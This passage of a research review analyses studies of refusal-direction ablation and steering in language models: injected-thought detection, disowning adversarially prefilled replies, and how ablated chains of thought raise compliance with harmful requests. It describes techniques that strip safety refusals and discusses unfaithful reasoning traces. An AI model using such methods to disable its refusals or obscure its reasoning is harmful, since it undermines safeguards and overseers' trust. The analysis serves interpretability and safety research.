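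The remaining support comes from the mechanism. The researchers identified features in Gemma's MLP layers, which they call gates, that promote the answer "No" by default. Hundreds of thousands of weaker features, called evidence carriers, respond to different injections and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to their no-injection values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

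The gates respond to injections much the same way after refusal ablation, and the same MLP layer remains the most important. In the base model, which has had no training as an assistant, the gates respond much more weakly and no layer stands out. The base model also can't do the task, since it reports an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there is one. These results count against the idea that ablation built a new detector.

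### What the gains leave open

Ablation left the mechanism mostly intact, but some evidence carriers correlated less with detection in the ablated model. The researchers suggest that this model may draw on evidence from other routes that the intact model doesn't use. If so, part of the gain comes from those routes rather than from releasing a suppressed ability. The gates' survival also doesn't explain how removing the refusal direction raises detection. The main axis separating the concepts Gemma detects from those it misses is almost at right angles to the refusal direction (their cosine similarity is −0.09), so ablation is unlikely to act on that axis directly.

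The injections may also have disturbed the two versions of the model by different amounts, even at the same nominal strength. The researchers computed the concept vectors separately for each version, so the ablated model's "bread" vector was different from the intact model's. This is a reasonable choice, because a vector taken from one network may not mean the same thing in another. But if the ablated model's vectors were longer, its injections would be easier to notice. In the intact model, doubling the injection strength raised detection from 10.8% to about 38%. Injecting the same vectors into both versions would show how much of the ablated model's gain is due to the difference in vectors.

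The gain also varies between models. At its best setting, ablation raised the difference between hit and false-alarm rates by 58 percentage points in Gemma and by 15 in OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model. Averaged over injection depths at the lower strength, the gain was 33 points in Gemma and negligible in OLMo. These comparisons can't show whether sensitivity changed, because each setting had only ten control trials, and a model with no false alarms in ten trials could still have a true rate as high as 26%. Selection probably doesn't explain Gemma's main result, since the researchers had tuned its ablation for compliance and coherence, not for detection.

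### The same reports without ablation

If an intact model can notice injections but denies it, a better prompt should get it to report some of them. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a large effect of this kind in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then asked about it after the injection had stopped. The model had to rely on what the injection had left in its stored activations.

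With a plain description of the experiment, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. If we treat them as hit and false-alarm rates, which is only a rough approximation, d′ rises from about 0.1 to about 2.2. This improvement is much clearer than the one in Gemma, and the researchers achieved it without changing the model.

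Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found traces of the missing reports inside the model. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into the probabilities that the model would give if it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% in late layers and then dropped sharply in the last two or three. The release interpretation needs this kind of evidence from an intact model, but the result doesn't identify refusal as the cause of the drop. They consider that the drop could come from training on human feedback, from a denial the model learned from its original training text, or from a tendency to fall back on "no" when a question is unfamiliar.

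The prompt's effect is inconsistent, which makes it hard to interpret. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. The Qwen model did best, at 84%, when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and padded the prompt with meaningless text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that giving Gemma hints about what an injection might be like led to fewer hits and more false alarms.

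An injection may also lead a model to answer "yes" partly by making it less certain, which moves it away from a default "no". In the Qwen model, injections hardly changed the answers to control questions with obvious answers. But on control questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points. In several conditions, this shift was larger than the shift on the question about injected thoughts.

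### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

In smaller models, more "yes" answers may be unrelated to introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) injected concepts into small models while asking them questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. It concludes that the ordinary yes-or-no test is confounded in these models, because injection makes them more likely to answer "yes" in general. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which found that language models don't report injected pain states, describes the same explanation for detection in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

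Intact Gemma passes this check. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked it 100 factual questions whose answer is "no", and no injection changed an answer to "yes". Running the same check on the ablated model would be useful, since ablation could remove whatever limits a shift toward "yes".

Asking a model where a change occurred, rather than whether one did, prevents it from scoring higher just by saying "yes" more readily. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked models to say which. All three models tested, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, beat the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy was low when the concept's name was written at that position without an injection, so the models weren't just looking for an odd word. Higher scores after refusal ablation would be good evidence of improved sensitivity, whereas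 unchanged scores would suggest that ablation only affects reporting.

A model may correctly report that a concept was injected into its activations without being able to identify the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and a Llama model with 405 billion. Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of them, depending on the depth of the injection, but correctly named no more than 14%. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's.

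The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injection. If the models had partial access to the injected content, we would expect wrong guesses related to it, such as "music" for "violin". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then guess the concept. When the models name the right concept, it is because the injection makes them more likely to mention it.

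A priming experiment supports this. Lederman and Mahowald placed the concept's name in the conversation before the question, as if the model had just said it. Priming improved naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen but detection by at most 11. It caused no false alarms on control trials, so the models weren't simply reacting to the odd word.

Their controls also have limits. The false-alarm rates of zero come from 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, which are compatible with true rates of up to about 10% and 6%. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials with an injection that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald think the effect is real at such settings. But at many other depths, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, which suggests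 it tended to say yes to this type of question.

If the content-agnostic account is right, the added reports in Gemma after refusal ablation show, at most, that the ablated model detects an anomaly more often. The rise in correct naming from 4.6% to 24.1% would largely result from the increase in reports.

### A direction for saying "yes"

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested more directly what happens when an intervention makes Gemma more inclined to report an injection. Using only trials that contained an injection, they took the difference between the model's activations when it leaned towards "yes" and when it leaned towards "no" as a "yes" direction. They then added this direction while the model stated what it saw in an image, whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was, and found that the effect depended on the prompt.

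When the prompt asked about the injection before the image, the unaided model never reported an injection. With the "yes" direction added, it reported 80% of injections and correctly named 39%, with one false alarm on twelve neutral images. The concept was evidently already available and only the report was missing, so this result comes close to demonstrating that the added direction released an existing ability.

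With an introduction adapted from Lindsey's, the same direction raised reports to 39%, but the model correctly named the thought in under 3% of trials. In about half of the trials, it described the concept as visible in the image, although it wasn't there. The model had access to the concept but attributed it to the wrong source, and making it say "yes" didn't correct that.

With the researchers' standard prompt, under which Gemma had already done well, the direction mainly caused false alarms. The false alarm rate reached 83%, with Gemma reporting thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness".

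Refusal ablation in the text-only experiment looks most like the case in which adding the direction restored both reports and names. Naming rose along with reports, and false alarms rose but stayed far below 83%. But a higher rate of reports means little by itself, because adding the same direction to the same model recovered a withheld report, produced a "yes" with the wrong explanation, or made the model invent thoughts, depending on the wording of the question.

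### Disowning inserted text

Refusal ablation has the opposite effect on another kind of self-report. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, researchers wrote the opening words of a model's reply, which led it to comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. They then asked the model whether it had intended to say that. They measured recognition as the share of ordinary replies that the model claimed as intended minus the share of manipulated replies that it claimed.

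No model was reliable before ablation, though some did fairly well. The best, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, claimed its ordinary replies 74 percentage points more often than the manipulated ones. After refusal ablation, the difference was within 6 points of zero in all six models tested. Gemma3-27B, whose reports of injected concepts had risen so much, was the largest model to show a clear contrast between refusal ablation and random ablation. On the full set of requests, removing random directions left its recognition score near the original level, at 18 points on average, while removing the refusal direction cut it to 2. In the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, random ablation also reduced recognition, and in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model it reduced recognition about as much as refusal ablation did.

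The reasons that models gave for disowning a reply suggest that they judge whether the text is something they would say, with harmfulness seeming to be the main clue. Llama models mostly cited their policies, and Gemma models mostly blamed a failure of their safety protocols. When the inserted words were harmless, two of the Qwen models no longer distinguished manipulated replies from ordinary ones. Judging text this way requires no access to a model's own activations. This explanation also makes the effect of ablation look less like a loss of self-knowledge, because a refusal-ablated model often would write a harmful reply unaided. When it says that it meant to write one, it may be correctly describing how it now behaves.

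This explanation fits the Gemma models less well. They disowned harmless inserted text at least as strongly as harmful text, so they must have relied on something besides harm.

Lindsey's version of the test comes closer to introspection. Claude Opus 4.1 normally denied intending an out-of-place word, such as "bread", that Lindsey had inserted into its reply. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the model's activations before that point, it answered that the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. Inj

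ection affected these answers most at an earlier layer than the one where the model best detected injected thoughts, which suggests that the two kinds of self-report use different mechanisms.

Results from the trained vector that improved Gemma's detection of injected concepts support the same conclusion. In a test with inserted text, adding the vector reduced the share of insertions that Gemma recognised from 36% to 16%, and the false alarm rate from 5.6% to 3.1%. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.24 to 0.88, so Gemma became worse at telling inserted text from its own, as well as less likely to say that text was inserted.

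## What does ablation show about reasoning written out step by step?

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, often thousands of words long, and each new word depends on the ones already written. Ablation can therefore affect an answer both by changing the activations that produce it and by changing the chain of thought that comes before it. A better or worse answer doesn't by itself show which change caused it.

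### How a small change spreads through the text

A language model produces one token at a time. It adds each new token to the text, then processes the longer text to choose the next one. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens written so far, the activations at step t are

hₜ = f(request, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Ablation changes f at every step. Once it has changed a token, it also changes the input to f at every later step. The changed token would stay in the input even if researchers then switched the ablation off.

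Even a mild ablation will almost certainly change the text of a long chain of thought. If it changes the model's choice of token only once in a thousand times, the chance that a chain of thought of 5,000 tokens stays the same is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Most altered words make no difference to the answer, but small losses can add up. Imagine a problem that takes 20 steps, each of which the intact model gets right 99% of the time. It solves the problem in 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of attempts. If ablation lowers the figure to 98% per step, it solves the problem in only 0.98²⁰, or 67%. A one-point loss that a test with short answers would hardly detect has become a 15-point loss. (A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will lose less than this.)

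The written reasoning can also undo part of an ablation. Directional ablation stops every layer from writing along the refusal direction, but the model can still state that a request is illegal and then take that sentence as input at the next step. The text may therefore carry forward information that the activations no longer can. This would be a kind of compensation, like the self-repair between layers, but it would happen through the generated text.

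### Four models that reason before they refuse

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied refusal in a single reasoning model in *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*. They then extended the work to four models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Three had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

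To measure how much the chain of thought affects the answer, the researchers gave the intact models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. Each model wrote up to five chains of thought per request, and up to five answers from each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing reply). The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores, both over all answers to the same request and over answers that follow the same chain of thought.

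| Model | Same request | Same request and same chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain of thought roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models and nearly eliminated it in GPT-OSS. In one DeepSeek Llama example, three of five chains led to refusal in all ten sampled answers, and the other two led to full compliance in all ten.

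This is good causal evidence because, for a given request, chance decides which chain of thought the model writes, much as a coin toss assigns volunteers to groups in a trial. The model also carries nothing from the chain to the answer that it couldn't recompute from the text. So if two chains for the same request lead to different answers, the difference in the text must be the cause.

A chain of thought that ends by announcing a refusal could determine the outcome even if the *arguments* before the announcement were padding. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the outcome sometimes depended on the first sentence alone. For one request, the researchers supplied five opening sentences with similar meanings and let the model continue 15 times from each. The average score ranged from 0 to 0.98, depending on the opening sentence. The same sentences gave averages from 0.06 to 0.93 in the DeepSeek Qwen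 model, which had learned from the same larger model. In GPT-OSS, however, the decision developed gradually over the chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may have taught the DeepSeek models the form of deliberation without all of its function, though GPT-OSS also differs from them in size.

### Two refusal directions and their side effects

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each model, one from activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and the other from activations averaged over the chain of thought. The cosine similarity between the two was generally low, which they take as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal in these models.

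They may be right, but Joad and colleagues showed with their eleven directions that distinct directions don't have to mean separate mechanisms. The two directions here also come from different kinds of token, one from the fixed markers after a request and the other from ordinary prose, and activations on the two kinds would differ anyway.

The effects of removing the two directions differed less than one would expect from the angle between them. On 24 requests that all four models always refused, removing the reasoning direction raised DeepSeek Llama's average score to 0.89, compared with 0.29 for the prompt direction. In the other three models, removing the prompt direction gave scores 0.04 to 0.11 higher than removing the reasoning direction, a difference too small to be strong evidence with only 24 requests.

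An average score near the middle of the scale may also hide two different outcomes. Removing the prompt direction from GPT-OSS gave an average of 0.56, but 40% of its chains of thought never finished because the model got stuck in loops or produced gibberish, and these counted as 0. The finished replies must therefore have averaged about 0.93. The ablation had mostly removed refusal, but it had also damaged the model's ability to reach an answer.

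The researchers removed the reasoning direction and tested whether the models got worse at difficult but harmless tasks. They used AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and BBEH Mini, a collection of hard reasoning puzzles. Scores fell in all but two of the evaluations, typically by 5 to 30% of their original value, so a model that scored 50% before would score between 35% and 47.5% after.

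The error bars are one standard error either way, which is narrow, since such a bar misses the true value about a third of the time. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. A model that solves 40% of them in a single pass has a standard error of about 9 points, so a relative loss of 20%, or 8 points, is smaller than one error bar. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single result. With four models and three tests there are twelve comparisons, and if rises and falls were equally likely, ten or more falls would occur only about 2% of the time. (The models answered the same questions, so the comparisons aren't fully independent.)

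Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general ability. That is one explanation, but the study reports no random-direction control, so deleting some other direction might have done as much harm over such long texts. Arditi and colleagues also favoured directions whose removal changed little on harmless requests, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues selected for compliance and for coherent, complete replies. Some of the extra damage in reasoning models may come from that choice and not from the way the models reason.

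Another possibility is that the direction helps the model solve hard problems. In the earlier study of DeepSeek Llama, activations pointed most strongly along it where the model wrote that it should be careful, and the researchers called it the "caution" direction. The cautious passages they examined concerned law and ethics, but if the direction also supports the caution that makes a model check its algebra, removing it would lower mathematics scores without damaging the model generally. A simple first test would be to count how often the ablated model checks its work on AIME problems.

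### Separating the direct effect from the effect of the text

Yamaguchi and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the written chain of thought in DeepSeek Llama. Deleting the caution direction everywhere raised the average score on harmful requests from 0 to 0.78, and deleting it only while the model wrote its chain of thought raised the score to 0.69. But the model's answer draws on stored activations from the chain of thought as well as on the words, and the direction had been deleted from those activations too. To measure the effect of the words alone, researchers have to give them to a model without the ablation.

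Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, did this with the same DeepSeek Llama model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They used steering, which shifts activations along the refusal direction by a set amount instead of deleting the component, so the results may not apply exactly to ablation. The table shows the percentage of requests the model complied with.

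| Chain of thought | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| The original one, leading to refusal | 0% | 39% |
| A new one, written under steering | 48% | 94% |
| None | not reported | 70% |

The text is the same across the first row, so the rise from 0 to 39% is a *direct* effect of steering. (A second way of computing the direction gave 43%.) Steering is off throughout the first column, so the rise from 0 to 48% is a *text-mediated* effect, which comes entirely from words that an altered model wrote and an unaltered model then read.

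With both changes, compliance reached 94%. If steering is counted first, its direct effect is 39 points and the new text adds 55; if the text is counted first, its effect is 48 points and steering adds 46. Either way, about half of the effect passes through the written words. This split is rough, because the 39% is the best result from steering at several places in the network, and the best place may differ between conditions. With 100 requests, each intermediate figure also has a standard error of about 5 points.

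The 70% for steering without a chain of thought is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues compare it with the 39% and conclude that the original text reinforced refusal, partly counteracting the steering. This is plausible, and we would expect it if words can restore a signal that an intervention has removed. But the comparison lacks a control for removing the chain of thought, which might by itself make a model trained to use one comply more often. In that case, some of the 70% has nothing to do with the text counteracting the steering.

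The experiment also doesn't show which words in the reasoning affect compliance. In the examples the researchers inspected, the original chains of thought discussed ethics at length and the steered ones left it out. The researchers note that they haven't tested whether deleting the ethical passages would raise compliance.

The 48% figure matters most for claims about hidden abilities. It shows that an unsteered model can give an answer it would otherwise have refused because it is reading text from a steered one. If the same happened with a mathematical problem, the model's state when it answered might have nothing to do with why the answer was correct. We would instead need to know how the solution got into the text.

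### Harmfulness, mismatch and refusal in a larger model

Ablation studies usually treat refusal as one thing to remove. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* separates three directions in GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of the GPT-OSS model above. The first tracks how harmful a request seems before the model has reasoned about it, the second, a "mismatch" direction, tracks whether the chain of thought fits the request, and the third is a standard refusal direction. To compare their effects, the researchers steered along each direction and replaced parts of the chain of thought with their own text.

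Steering along the harmfulness direction changed behaviour smoothly, but strong steering made the model less capable. The refusal direction separated refusals from other replies better than either of the other directions, but steering along it worked badly, and the model deliberated endlessly. The larger Qwen models discussed earlier showed a similar gap between identifying refusals and controlling them.

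The mismatch direction affected how the model used what it had written. Pushing one way made the model comply abruptly, and pushing the other way made it doubt itself and reason in circles. The researchers interpret this direction as controlling whether explicit reasoning can override the model's first impression of a request. They call these effects "trust" and "intuition", though a less psychological description might fit as well. Still, the three directions clearly did different things, so an edit that disturbs more than one of them could change refusal, the quality of the reasoning and the use of that reasoning together.

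Reblitz-Richardson offers some independent evidence that reasoning can overturn an initial decision in this model family. In GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning could reverse the decision in one direction in all seven cases tried, and in the other direction in six of ten. The samples are tiny, but the results fit the gradual decisions that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in the same model. A Llama model in the same study reached its decision early.

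### Has ablation improved mathematics or logic?

No controlled study appears to have shown a clear gain in mathematics or logic after refusal ablation. The closest finding in reasoning models is from Yamaguchi and colleagues, where two of twelve benchmark results didn't fall, but that isn't evidence of a gain.

A larger comparison also found no clear improvement. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested 42 edited models against their originals on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. Some of the edits removed several directions or changed the weights in other ways. The change in a model's average score ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Young treats differences of one or two points on a benchmark as noise, and the best of 42 results would probably be a small gain even if no edit helped. In Young's previous study,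 the average change in ordinary chat models' arithmetic scores was also close to zero for the gentler methods.

One informal comparison posted online reports better arithmetic in 15 of 23 edited versions of a model, along with shorter reasoning. In another, of a different model, scores mostly changed by less than a point when only finished answers were counted. Such gains may come from the length limit that tests impose. Suppose an intact model finishes 90 of 100 problems within the limit and gets 81 right, while its ablated version writes less, finishes 97 and gets 87 right. The score rises by six points, but both versions are right on about 90% of the problems they finish.

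Counting only finished answers can mislead in the other direction, because the problems a model fails to finish tend to be the hardest. A better method is to raise the length limit until nearly every chain of thought finishes. If a gain disappears when the limit is raised, it came from shorter reasoning, which may be useful in practice but isn't a hidden mathematical ability.

### What a different chain of thought is evidence of

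Without a gain in scores, any evidence that ablation releases reasoning has to come from the text itself. An ablated model may write a longer chain of thought, consider options that the intact model never mentions, or reach the same answer by different steps. These changes do not necessarily show that the intact model had the same thoughts and refusal kept it from writing them down.

Length is the weakest sign of better reasoning, because loops and self-doubt also produce long chains of thought. Removing the reasoning direction made unfinished chains more common in all four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested. Longer chains indicate better reasoning only if accuracy also rises.

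Freer text is harder to judge, because a chain of thought is an incomplete record of what produces an answer. In one common test, researchers put a hint in a question and check whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an earlier result that models trained by reinforcement learning mention the hint less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models mention the hints they use more often than other models do, but far from always. So an idea missing from an intact model's chain of thought may still have influenced its answer. But if an ablated model writes the idea down, that doesn't show that the intact model had been computing it silently.

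Ablation may also change how the written reasoning relates to the model's computation. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes. The results suggested that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the chain as well as the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* adds that task difficulty affects how much the answer depends on the written reasoning.

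*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares DeepSeek reasoning models with models of the same size and architecture that lack reasoning training, and looks for mismatches at individual steps. The 14-billion-parameter model's alignment score was 0.056 higher than its counterpart's. The 32-billion-parameter model's score was 0.106 lower, mostly because of a single benchmark, and the smallest model's score hardly differed. If training can shift faithfulness either way, ablation may too. We therefore can't assume that an ablated model's chain of thought reflects its computation as well as the original's did, even if it sounds more candid.

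Yang and colleagues' design could avoid these doubts because it tests how the text affects the answer, not whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. On a mathematics test, the intact and ablated models would each finish problems from the other's chain of thought, with the final answer removed. If the ablated model still did better when continuing from the intact model's text, ablation would have changed how it uses reasoning. If the intact model did just as well when given the ablated model's text, the gain would come from what the ablated model wrote. But this would show only that the intact model can follow the solution, not that it could have found it.

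Researchers can also measure whether the intact model could have found the solution, since a language model assigns a probability to every token of any text. They can take a successful chain of thought from the ablated model and calculate how likely the intact model would have been to write each part. Suppose every part is likely except one sentence near the beginning, which doesn't contain the idea that solves the problem. If the intact model completes the solution by itself when given that sentence, it already had the method but rarely began that way. If unlikely tokens run through the whole solution, the ablated model reached its answer through reasoning that the intact model would almost never produce.
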